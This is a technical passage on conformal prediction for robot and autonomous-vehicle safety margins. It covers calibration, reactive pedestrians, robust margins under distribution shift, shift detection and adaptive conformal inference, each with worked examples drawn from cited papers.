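independent frames for estimating an average error. With ten drives, 300 frames per drive and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 20.

The number of locations can also limit a coverage guarantee. Chugh and Dorn's 685 calibration samples come from six places on German highways, and their coverage figures are good evidence for those places. For a guarantee about a new place, each location would count as one case, and with six cases the guaranteed coverage cannot exceed 6/7, or 86%.

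The unit of the guarantee also determines how often failures may occur. At ten frames per second, a 1% failure rate per frame means 360 failures an hour. Guaranteeing 95% safety per 30-second run still allows six violations an hour, because an hour contains 120 runs.

Suppose a developer wants at most one violation per 1,000 hours of such crossings. The permitted probability per run is then 1 in 120,000, and a finite margin requires at least 119,999 calibration runs, or about 1,000 hours of recordings. In general, guaranteeing at most one failure in a given number of hours takes about that many hours of independent calibration data.

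### A whole room as one sample

Even when a whole drive is treated as one case, changing the margins can change the route. A vehicle with wider margins then sees obstacles from angles that may be missing from the calibration data. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) solve this problem for a four-legged robot that walks around chairs indoors. They count a whole room as one sample and calibrate on the worst viewpoint in it.

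1. Simulate 400 rooms, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs.
2. In each room, run an existing object detector from the same 2,000 robot positions.
3. Find the smallest margin that, added to every side of the predicted boxes, makes them contain all the visible chairs from every position. This is the room's score.
4. Compute the conformal margin from the 400 scores.

The 800,000 combinations of room and position thus provide 400 calibration cases. In a new room, the probability that the enlarged boxes contain every visible chair from all 2,000 positions is at least 85%. This guarantee holds for any route the robot plans among those positions. Dixit and colleagues also wanted 99% confidence that the 85% guarantee would hold with their particular calibration set, which means aiming for about 89% coverage.

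The resulting margin was 0.73 metres, compared with 0.02 metres for a baseline that averaged errors over positions as well as rooms. To test how each method performed when the route changed, they adjusted the weight the planner gave to the remaining distance to the goal.

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Trials with a missed obstacle | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | 1 | 54% | 14% |
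| Average position | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | 10 | 2% | 0% |

Calibrating on the worst position kept misses far below the 15% limit with both planners. The baseline exceeded the limit with both planners, and its collision rate differed sharply between the two.

A margin of 0.73 metres on each side would close many gaps if the robot relied on a single view. So it combines views and treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has put it inside an enlarged box. This is sound because the guarantee covers all viewing positions at once. If each view had a separate 85% guarantee, one bad view could remove a real chair from the robot's map, and more views would create more chances for this error.

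Dixit and colleagues then tested a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. It stayed safe in 90% of them, while the baseline collided in half. With three failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence, so this test is too small to confirm the 85% guarantee. The real rooms also contained four to eight chairs, while the simulated ones contained one to five, so the two were not exchangeable.

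The margin was larger with less calibration data. In a version that also retrained the detector, using 200 rooms for training and 200 for calibration gave a margin of 0.64 metres, and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in 76% of trials. With only 100 calibration rooms, the method has to aim for about 93% coverage to have 99% confidence of achieving 85%.

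For a car, the equivalent of a room might be an intersection. A 99.9% guarantee would then require at least 999 intersections, each with accurate obstacle positions and camera views from everywhere the car might be. Moving traffic is a harder problem because the method assumes that obstacles stay still, and a spot that was free in an earlier view may now have a pedestrian in it.

### When people respond to the margins

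Pedestrians also react to the car. If it leaves more room, some people who would have waited may cross, so the old recordings no longer describe their behavior. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not change the distribution of pedestrian paths. They consider this assumption approximately true for a car that drives conservatively.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly until the margins and the behaviour agree.

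1. Drive with the current margins, starting from zero, and record the other road users' paths.
2. For each look-ahead time, calibrate a new margin on the largest forecast error in each run.
3. Move most of the way from the old margin to the new one, for example 80% or 90%.
4. Repeat until the margins hardly change.

Repeatedly recalibrating the margin provably converges to a single stable state if the product of two numbers is below 1. The first is how much the distribution of paths shifts per metre of change in the margin, and the second is how much the calibrated margin changes per unit of that shift. If a 1-metre change in the margin leads to a 0.6-metre change at the next calibration, the following changes shrink to 0.36 metres, then 0.22, and so on. If it leads to a change of more than a metre, the changes may grow. The safety guarantee applies to the stable state, not to the rounds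 before it.

The second number can be much larger than 1, although Binny and Dixit argue that it is at most 1 under mild assumptions. Suppose 4.9% of pedestrians step out unexpectedly and cause a forecast error of 3 metres, while the error for everyone else is 0.2 metres. A margin that covers 95% of errors is then 0.2 metres. If the share who step out rises to 5.1%, the margin jumps to 3 metres, although the average error grows by less than a centimetre. The second number is 500 in this example because the margin grows 500 times as much as the average error. The convergence condition is therefore a strong assumption wherever people make all-or-nothing choices.

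Tests of the method used simulated vehicles that avoid one another. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used calibrated margins, and in the three-vehicle test, all three did. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Test | Calibration | Forecast misses | Permitted misses | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | once | 0.3% | 15% | 0% | 90.5% |
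| Two vehicles | repeated | 12.4% | 15% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles | repeated, forecaster retrained | 4.1% | 15% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles | once | 40.4% | 10% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles | repeated | 11.0% | 10% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles | repeated, forecaster retrained | 7.1% | 10% | 0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating the margins only once made them far too wide with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, the margins were much too narrow. An engineer therefore cannot assume that margins from old data will be wide enough.

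Repeated calibration brought the misses close to the limit, but they stayed slightly above it in the version with three vehicles and no retraining. When Binny and Dixit ran that version past the stopping point, the margins started to change again, so a small change between two rounds is weak evidence that the process has settled.

### Allowing for the reaction in advance

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to keep every round safe, including those before the margins settle. The method starts with a radius large enough to be safe. After each round, it measures the radius q that would have been sufficient and adds an allowance for how much people might react to the next plan.

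The difficulty is that the allowance depends on the next plan, which depends on the next radius. Let r be the current radius, and let κ be the largest distance that people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius must then be at least

q + κ × |new radius − r|.

When q is no larger than r, the smallest solution is

new radius = (q + κ × r) / (1 + κ).

In a test with simulated quadcopters, the starting radius was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first measured radius was 1.31 metres. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. This equals the measured 1.31 metres plus 2.51 metres, the most that the others' paths could change when the radius shrank by 4.18 metres. The radius fell to about 1 metre by the fifth update.

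For each new plan, the theorem gives 95% confidence, over the calibration data, that the plan is safe with at least 90% probability, provided that the plan is feasible and κ is valid. A separate theorem proves that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3 and some further conditions hold. In the quadcopter test, the radius still settled with a κ of 0.6, so convergence is possible outside that range.

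In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round, the radius settled near 0.78 metres and coverage stayed on target. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the allowance, coverage dropped almost to zero in the early rounds. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and the pedestrian almost never stayed inside the resulting region for the whole run. The quadcopter test was less informative about safety because no collisions occurred under any of the rules. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

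The guarantee depends on knowing how strongly people react, and the paper's worst-case formula for this can be extremely loose. In the car-and-pedestrian simulation, the pedestrian moves away from the car at a speed that falls with distance. Even if the car never comes closer than 0.8 metres, the formula implies that changing the car's velocity by 1 metre per second could shift the pedestrian by about 190 metres within five seconds, which is too much for any useful radius to include. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore also allow an estimate from data, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

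Their theory also requires that small changes in the car's plan cause only small changes in each person's path. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may not behave like this. If the car arrives half a second later, someone who would have waited may step out, which changes their position by several metres. The average change over many pedestrians may be gradual, but the proof requires this of each individual's path.

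The experiments also repeat one encounter many times with a fixed plan, but a car on the road seldom meets the same situation twice. A developer would have to group similar encounters, such as unsignalled crossings at low speed, and introduce new margins in small steps. It may then be easier to estimate the share of pedestrians who change their decision, and use a guarantee that tolerates a limited change in the distribution, than to estimate how far each pedestrian moves.

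## Guarantees when deployment differs from calibration by a bounded amount

A margin calibrated in one set of conditions can be too small in another, even if other road users don't react to how the car drives. The loss of coverage depends on how much the forecast errors change, and that change is hard to predict from how different two places look.

### A new city and a new manoeuvre

In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two such changes on 49,787 vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. Their forecaster uses 2 seconds of a vehicle's motion to predict its position 6 seconds later, holding speed and heading constant. The score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, which had a median of 9.4 metres and a 90th percentile of 23.8 metres. Without any shift, a 90% margin calibrated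 on 1,000 trajectories averaged 24.0 metres and covered 90.1% of the others. A circle with that radius is too large for any planner to use, so the experiment is informative about calibration methods but not practical forecasting.

Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors, although traffic drives on opposite sides of the road in the two cities. The 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 metres in the other. A radius calibrated in either city would therefore cover about 90% of errors in the other. Long and colleagues did not compare methods on this shift.

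They then calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that turned. The 90th percentile rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres. The ordinary margin averaged 20.3 metres and covered only 66.9% of the turning vehicles. None of the 1,000 calibration sets produced a margin that reached 90% coverage.

A new manoeuvre can therefore matter more than a new place. But this forecaster uses no map and was not trained on data from either city, so it could not have become dependent on local driving patterns. A trained network may be. The ensemble tested on the Shifts data, for example, made larger errors in new cities and weather. The 24.0-metre margin calibrated on mixed driving is also too small for turning vehicles, so the problem exists within Boston, even without a move to Singapore. Calibrating turning vehicles as a separate group would solve it only if the car could predict which vehicles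 were about to turn.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Sometimes the conditions stay the same but their frequencies change. Suppose a calibration set has 950 dry drives and 50 rainy ones, and the car will operate in a city where 40% of drives are rainy. A 2-metre margin misses 38 of the dry drives (4%) and 15 of the rainy ones (30%), or 5.3% overall. In the new city it would miss about 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 30% = 14.4%.

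Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each case a weight:

weight = (frequency of its conditions in deployment) / (frequency in calibration).

A rainy drive gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and a dry one 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. The margin is the smallest score such that cases with scores at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new case, whose unknown score counts as infinite. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. In the example, the 15 rainy misses alone account for 120 of a total weight of about 1,008, or 12%, so the margin has to be larger than 2 metres.

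Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the data, so they knew the true weights. With a 90% target, ordinary margins covered 82.2% of the shifted cases and weighted margins covered 90.8%.

The guarantee requires that outcomes depend on conditions in the same way in both places. If drivers in the new city brake later in the same traffic, no weighting of the old drives will correct for it. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact when the ratios are known. Engineers usually have to estimate them, but this takes only unlabelled recordings from the new city. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish old recordings from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a recording a probability p of being new, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). Errors in these estimates can reduce coverage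 even if nothing has changed.

Every condition in deployment must also be possible in calibration. If the fleet has never recorded snow, there are no snowy cases to weight. Conditions that are rare in calibration can also make the margin infinite. If only one of 1,000 calibration drives were rainy, a new rainy drive would have a weight of 400 out of a total of 1,400. That weight is placed at infinity, and because it is more than 10% of the total, the 90% margin would be infinite.

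Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for its effective size:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the 950 dry and 50 rainy drives, the rule of thumb gives an effective size of about 280, so coverage varies more between calibration sets than it would with 1,000 equally weighted drives. Some guarantees for a particular calibration set are far more pessimistic because they depend on the largest weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. A bound scaled by the maximum weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller, whereas the rule of thumb reduces its size by only about a sixth because so few cases have the large weight.

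Similar weights can correct for a change in how common each kind of road user is, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls label shift. This correction might apply in a city with more cyclists, as long as cyclists there look the same to the camera. For a short list of named conditions, however, calibrating by group is simpler because its guarantee covers every mixture of the groups without any ratios.

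### Total-variation distance

An engineer who cannot describe a shift in detail may still be able to bound its size. One measure of size is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. It also equals the smallest share of cases that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If fog goes from 5% of driving to 15% and nothing else changes, the distance is at most 0.10.

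Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use this distance to bound the loss of coverage:

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

The engineer fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 in advance for each calibration case i. The number dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the full sequence of data and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the distribution of the sequence, so the loss is zero whatever the weights. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

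Fixed weights that discount older data can reduce the effect of drift, but they also shrink the effective sample. Suppose a fleet calibrates on one drive from each of the past 100 weeks, and the distance between past and present conditions grows by 0.002 a week. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by 20 percentage points. If the latest drive has a weight of 0.95, the one before it 0.95², and so on, the allowed loss falls to about 7 points. But the new case then has 5% of the total weight, so a margin for 95% coverage would be infinite.

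A simpler and tighter bound holds if all the calibration cases come from one distribution. By the definition of total variation distance, a threshold that covers 90% of the calibration population covers at least 90% − d of a population at distance d from it. The more general result has a factor of two because its proof swaps two cases, which changes the sequence in two places.

Barber and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that uses only the scores, which can be much tighter because many differences between two places don't affect a model's errors. Street images from Boston and Singapore may be easy to tell apart, which puts the distance between the two image distributions close to 1, but the forecast errors were almost the same. The scores changed much more for turning vehicles. A radius that covered about 90% of straight driving covered 67% of turns, so the distance between the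 two error distributions is at least 0.23.

### Margins for every shift within a budget

In robust conformal prediction, the engineer chooses in advance how far the deployment distribution may be from the calibration distribution, then enlarges the margin until it is valid for every distribution within that distance.

The rule is simplest when the shift is measured in total variation distance. Calibrating at 95% keeps coverage at or above 90% under any shift of up to 0.05. With 999 calibration cases, the margin is then the 950th smallest score instead of the 900th. If the allowed shift is as large as the permitted error rate, the required level is 100% and the prediction set is infinite. For example, a shift of 0.10 could move a tenth of all pedestrians any distance from their forecasts, so no finite circle could be guaranteed to contain 90% of them.

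This makes total variation hard to use for rare failures. For 99.9% coverage, the budget must stay below 0.001, and it is used up if one drive in 1,000 takes place in conditions absent from calibration.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe a method by Cauchois and colleagues that covers a wider family of distances, called f-divergences, which compare distributions through the ratios of their probabilities. One member is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. With a budget of 0.05 and plenty of data, the calibration level b for 90% coverage solves

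0.9 × ln(0.9/b) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/(1 − b)) = 0.05,

which gives b = 96.9%. With a budget of 0.10, b is about 98.3%, and it never reaches 100% for any finite budget. The reason is that a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence rules out anything that was impossible in calibration. It therefore excludes the entirely new conditions that make total-variation margins infinite.

Wasserstein distances measure how far the scores move. In the strictest version, a bound of 0.5 metres lets every forecast error grow by up to 0.5 metres, so the engineer adds 0.5 metres to the margin. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines this with total variation. It lets a share ρ of the scores move without limit and the rest move by at most η. The engineer raises the calibration level by ρ and adds η to the resulting margin.

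Long and colleagues compared these methods on the shift from straight driving to turning. Some versions aim for 90% coverage on average. Others aim to reach that coverage with at least 90% of calibration sets, by using a higher percentile or adding a fixed distance.

| Permitted change in the errors | Allowance for limited data | Coverage of turns | Calibration sets reaching 90% | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
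| none | average only | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| 8 m | higher percentile | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
| 8 m | added distance | 92.3% | 99.1% | 31.5 m |
| 5 m, and 5% without limit | average only | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| 5 m, and 5% without limit | higher percentile | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |
| 5 m, and 5% without limit | added distance | 94.1% | 99.9% | 33.1 m |

Every robust method restored coverage, with a radius about 1.5 to 2 times the original. A total-variation budget could not have restored coverage with any finite radius, because the total-variation distance of at least 0.23 exceeds the permitted error rate of 0.10. A radius of about 30 metres is enough for this shift.

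However, the shift was larger than the 8-metre budget, so the results for that budget are not evidence that its guarantee works. Long and colleagues explain that this kind of Wasserstein distance equals the largest gap between matching percentiles of the two distributions, and the 90th percentile alone moved by 9.5 metres. The margin was still large enough because the allowance for limited data had added almost 3 metres.

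The choice of budget matters more here than the choice of method, and Long and colleagues had test results to guide their choice. In a similar experiment on ImageNet, they chose a budget that let one method reach 90% coverage at the mildest of five levels of image corruption. That budget was too small at higher levels. Ordinary coverage fell from 87% under the mildest noise to 50% under the heaviest, and the most reliable robust method kept its guarantee only at the two mildest levels. A margin budgeted for light fog can likewise be too small in thick fog.

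### Checking driving rules during a drive

The same correction works for requirements more complicated than keeping a forecast inside a circle. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about time, such as "always stay at least 2 metres from every pedestrian" or "stop within 5 seconds of the light turning red". Lindemann and colleagues describe run-time verification as checking partway through a drive whether its possible continuations will satisfy such a rule. The answer can be yes, no or inconclusive.

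A rule can be assigned a slack, a number that is positive if the drive satisfies the rule. For the pedestrian rule, the slack is the smallest clearance during the drive minus 2 metres. If a drive must satisfy two rules, its slack is the smaller of the two. The monitor forecasts the rest of the drive and computes the slack. Calibration on complete recorded drives measures how far the forecast slack tends to exceed the actual slack.

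Suppose the forecast slack is 1.0 metre, and the overestimate is below 0.7 metres in 90% of drives, below 0.9 metres in 95% and below 1.2 metres in 97%. At 90% confidence, the rule passes the check both without a shift and with a total-variation budget of 0.05. With a budget of 0.07 it does not pass, and the car must treat the answer as inconclusive. Larger budgets produce more inconclusive answers and therefore more fallbacks. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues developed a version of this check for f-divergence budgets in 2024.

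As with any selection, the 90% applies to all drives and can be lower among those that pass the check.

### Generating calibration data for the new conditions

Rahaman and colleagues try to reduce the shift before allowing for it. They assume that the environment changes with something the car can measure, such as traffic density, and train a diffusion model to produce calibration data for any value of that measurement. A diffusion model turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. The model could generate whole paths for the surrounding vehicles, but this is slow, so in the experiments it generates only forecast errors. The planner computes its margin from these errors and adds an allowance for the model's inaccuracy.

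Rahaman and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other vehicles. They set up ten environments, moving the other vehicles' destinations sideways by a different amount in each. They trained the diffusion model on five environments and tested the planner on all ten. The car identified its environment from the other vehicles' average sideways speed during a short observation period.

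When the car planned only once, at the start, margins from the original environment led to frequent safety violations. Generated errors without an allowance also led to violations. With the allowance, coverage stayed at or above its 90% target and the car was almost always safe. Replanning reduced collisions for all the methods, even where coverage was poor.

One way of computing the allowance uses a theoretical bound on the root-mean-square distance between the generated and true errors, but the experiments add this bound to the margin as if it limited the largest distance. Suppose the model underestimates 1% of errors by 3 metres and gets the rest exactly right. The root-mean-square distance is √(0.01 × 3²) = 0.3 metres, but the largest is 3 metres. A Lévy–Prokhorov budget would fix this. If the root-mean-square distance is 0.3 metres, at most (0.3/1.5)² = 4% of errors can be off by more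 than 1.5 metres, so raising the calibration level by 4 percentage points and adding 1.5 metres would be valid, though much more cautious than adding 0.3 metres.

Planning could also be too slow. The simulated car takes a step every 125 milliseconds, and planning took 42 milliseconds per step without generated data but up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated errors. Rahaman and colleagues still consider this fast enough for real-time use.

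Calibration cases for rare failures are scarce, and a diffusion model can generate plenty of data. A million generated errors would allow a finite margin at 99.9999% coverage. But they contain no evidence about failures that the model never learned, so the allowance for the model's inaccuracy would have to account for those failures.

### Where a budget could come from

Long and colleagues call estimating the budget an open problem. Rahaman and colleagues think this is impossible without prior knowledge, and suggest either treating the budget as an adjustable safety margin or estimating it from a few labelled trajectories in the new environment. When the new environment has no labelled data, they combine data from the most similar recorded environments. This is reasonable if the new environment's traffic density lies between two recorded ones, but less so if it is far outside the recorded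 range.

Estimating the budget from labelled data in the new environment is rarely worthwhile, because the same data could calibrate a new margin. If an engineer has 100 independent labelled cases from a new city, the 91st smallest score is a valid 90% margin for that city, with no budget needed. Those cases determine the share of errors below any threshold only to within 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, according to the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the gap between a sample's distribution and the true one. That uncertainty is larger than the 10% error allowance, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,600 cases.

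A company can use its earlier expansions to bound how far forecast errors will shift in a new city. Suppose it has opened in nine cities and measured how far the errors in each shifted from those in the calibration data. If the tenth city is exchangeable with the first nine, the probability that its shift is larger than any of theirs is at most 10%. The company can therefore use the largest shift so far as its bound before collecting any labels in the tenth city. The exchangeability assumption is doubtful if the company opened in the easiest cities first. Nine cities are also too few to support a bound that should hold 99.9% of the time.

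### Detecting a shift from the acceptance rate

In the new city, the car collects images much faster than people can label them. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) detect a shift without labels by measuring how often a selective predictor accepts its inputs (*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*).

1. On unlabelled images from the original conditions, choose ten confidence thresholds with acceptance rates spread between 10% and just under 100%.
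2. For each threshold, compute a lower bound on the true acceptance rate, using the binomial calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for selective risk.
3. In operation, take a window of recent images and measure the acceptance rate at each threshold.
4. Average the amounts by which these rates fall short of their bounds, and raise an alarm if a statistical test finds the average significantly above zero.

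The ten thresholds are useful because a shift may be visible only at some of them. In one test, with a window of 1,000 photographs of objects outside ImageNet's categories, the acceptance rate stayed within its bound at the 90% threshold but fell far short around the 40% threshold.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues fitted the detector on 49,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on changes including noise, rotation and deliberate manipulation. With ResNet-50, the probability that a shifted window scored higher than a normal one was 78% for windows of 10 images and 95% for windows of 50. The method stores only ten thresholds and their bounds. One check took less than a millisecond, compared with 95 seconds for the best competing method with a million reference images.

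The statistical test in step 4 is less convincing. The bounds limit the true acceptance rate, but a window's measured rate also varies by chance. With 50 normal images and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so it will fall below a bound just under 50% almost half the time. The test also treats results at the ten thresholds as independent, although they come from the same images. Setting the alarm level from many windows of normal data would be safer. This problem does not affect the 78% and 95% figures, because they do not depend on the alarm level.

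A car's recent frames are not a random sample, so fifty consecutive images from one tunnel could trigger an alarm even if tunnels were well represented in the calibration data. For a fleet, a window with one image from each of many cars would be closer to the random sample the method assumes. This window would detect a change across a city, but not one that affects a single car.

Even a reliable alarm based on the acceptance rate tracks the model's confidence rather than its error rate. It does not go off when the model is confidently wrong about new objects, and it can go off when confidence drops without any increase in errors.

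Monitoring the acceptance rate can show that a budget on the inputs is too small. If the true rate falls from 90% to 80%, the probability of acceptance has changed by 0.10, so the total-variation distance between the old and new inputs is at least 0.10. This rules out a budget of 0.05 on the inputs, although a budget on the errors might still hold, as it could between Boston and Singapore. A steady acceptance rate does not show that a budget is large enough, because the inputs may have changed in ways that do not affect confidence. After an alarm, the engineer still needs labelled cases from the new conditions to find out whether the margin is too small.

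## Adjusting the margin while driving

An engineer has to guess the shift budget before the drive, and if the guess is too small, the margin stays too small for the whole drive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the margin during use, widening it after misses and narrowing it after successes. Their guarantee needs no assumptions about the data, not even exchangeability. But it covers only the long-run average over one stream of forecasts, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) classes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee.

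### The update

Adaptive conformal inference keeps a working error level αₜ, which can drift away from the target α. At each step, the margin is the smallest recent error that at least a share 1 − αₜ of the recent errors do not exceed. When the car sees the outcome, the level changes by a small amount that depends on a step size γ:

- after a miss, αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − 1)
- after a success, αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γα

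A lower level means a larger margin. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.01, and the margin comes from a fixed list of 100 past errors, of which the 90th, 91st and 92nd smallest are 1.40, 1.45 and 1.52 metres.

| Step | Working level | Margin | Forecast error | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.40 m | 1.9 m | miss | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 1.45 m | 1.6 m | miss | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 1.52 m | 0.7 m | success | 0.083 |
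| 4 | 0.083 | 1.52 m | 0.5 m | success | 0.084 |

A miss moves the level nine times as far as a success, so the level holds steady only if one forecast in ten misses. In practice, new errors also replace old ones in the list.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered the counties by time zone, and coverage with a fixed level dropped well below 90% whenever the zone changed. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if misses were independent and random.

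### Proof of the long-run bound

After T steps, the updates add up to

final level = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses),

which rearranges to

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − final level) / (γT).

The level can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ. Below 0, the method outputs an infinite margin, which cannot miss, so the level rises. Above 1, it outputs an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. No single step is larger than γ. The average miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

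(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof uses no probability, so it holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chose to defeat the method.

With γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 91/T. Guaranteeing an average miss rate within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 9,100 steps, or about 15 minutes at ten steps per second. Most of those steps are needed only to rule out too few misses. The same equation shows that the miss rate can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 11/T. The number of misses can thus exceed 10% of the steps by at most 11, and 1,100 steps are enough to guarantee that the rate is no more than one percentage point too high.

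| Step size γ | Most extra misses | Time to within 1 point, too many misses | Time to within 1 point, either side | Misses in a row from level 0.1 before the margin is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 101 | 17 minutes | 2.5 hours | 112 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 12 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 20 seconds | 100 seconds | 2 |

A large step size makes the margin swing between very small and infinite, which is why Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of 0.005 for their tests. Larger step sizes look better in every column of the table except the last.

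### Misses can cluster where they matter

The bound does not limit when the misses happen. Suppose an engineer counts every frame without a pedestrian as a success. With γ = 0.01, 90 seconds of empty road would raise the level from 0.1 to 1, leaving almost no margin for the first pedestrian. The next 112 forecasts could all miss before the level falls below 0, so the car would drive past people for 11 seconds with margins that are too small. The miss rate over all 1,012 steps would be 11.1%, which the bound allows. Updating only when someone is present would prevent this failure, but a run of easy pedestrians before a difficult one has a similar effect.

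Gibbs and Candès also bound the miss probability at a single time step, assuming that conditions follow a stable random process. The bound depends on how fast the ideal working level moves. If that level moves by an average of 0.0001 per step and γ has the best value, about 0.014, the typical gap between the miss probability and the target can still be up to 12 percentage points. With a 10% target, the miss probability at a typical step could be as high as 22%.

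### Meeting the target by abstaining

A planner cannot plan a path around an infinite region, so an infinite margin amounts to abstaining. If a forecaster is so bad that every finite margin misses, the method repeats a cycle of one miss followed by nine infinite margins. The miss rate is then exactly 10%, although the forecasts are useless and the car is in fallback nine tenths of the time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) points out that alternating between empty and full prediction sets in the right proportion also satisfies the long-run bound. Anyone reporting a miss rate from this method should also report how often the margin was infinite.

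This drawback is partly unavoidable. Srinivas (2025) proves in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that, on arbitrary sequences, a method that keeps its intervals close in length to the best fixed interval must miss more often than the target rate.

### A drone and a frisbee

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses adaptive margins in a planner that replans at every step, like the fixed-margin planner described earlier. The method keeps a separate working level for each number of steps predicted ahead. Its theorem limits the long-run share of steps on which the vehicle comes too close to anyone, provided the planner always finds a path.

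In their test, a simulated drone had to avoid a thrown frisbee, replanning 20 times a second. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of two permitted miss rates and compared the adaptive margins with those from a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that assumes normally distributed errors.

| Permitted misses | Margins | Runs with a feasible plan | Frisbee avoided in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
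| 2.5% | adaptive | 83.8% | 99.2% |
| 2.5% | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% |
| 5% | adaptive | 80.9% | 100% |
| 5% | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% |

With adaptive margins, the drone passed 36% to 45% closer to the frisbee on average. Dixit and colleagues count this as an advantage because the margins were less cautious. But the planner failed to find a path in 16% to 19% of runs, so the theorem's main assumption often did not hold. They attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the margin when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

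They also replace the infinite margin with the largest error physically possible given how hard the obstacle can accelerate. This is sound if the cap is right, but they also stop the working level from going below 0, which breaks the proof. In the example with γ = 0.01, a miss at level 0.001 lowers the level to −0.008, and the method then has to use the cap for eight steps. If the level stops at 0, the method stops using the cap after a single success, and forecasts that keep getting worse could miss on every second step. Letting the level go negative, and using the cap whenever it does, would restore the guarantee.

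### Feedback that arrives late

Each update depends on whether the last forecast missed. At ten time steps per second, the result of a forecast three seconds ahead is available only 30 steps later. Dixit and colleagues therefore check the forecast from 30 steps ago, but they compare its error with the latest margin instead of the one the planner used at the time. As a result, the long-run bound for longer forecasts applies to margins that the planner did not use, and their safety theorem relies only on forecasts one step ahead.

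In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) check each forecast against its own margin. With a delay of 30 steps, this splits the forecasts into 30 interleaved sequences. Forecasts 1, 31, 61 and so on share one level, forecasts 2, 32, 62 and so on share another, and the original proof applies within each sequence. But each sequence is updated only once every three seconds, so guaranteeing an average within one percentage point could take 30 × 9,100 steps, or 7.6 hours. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) also updates several thresholds in turn, to cover forecasts over many steps.

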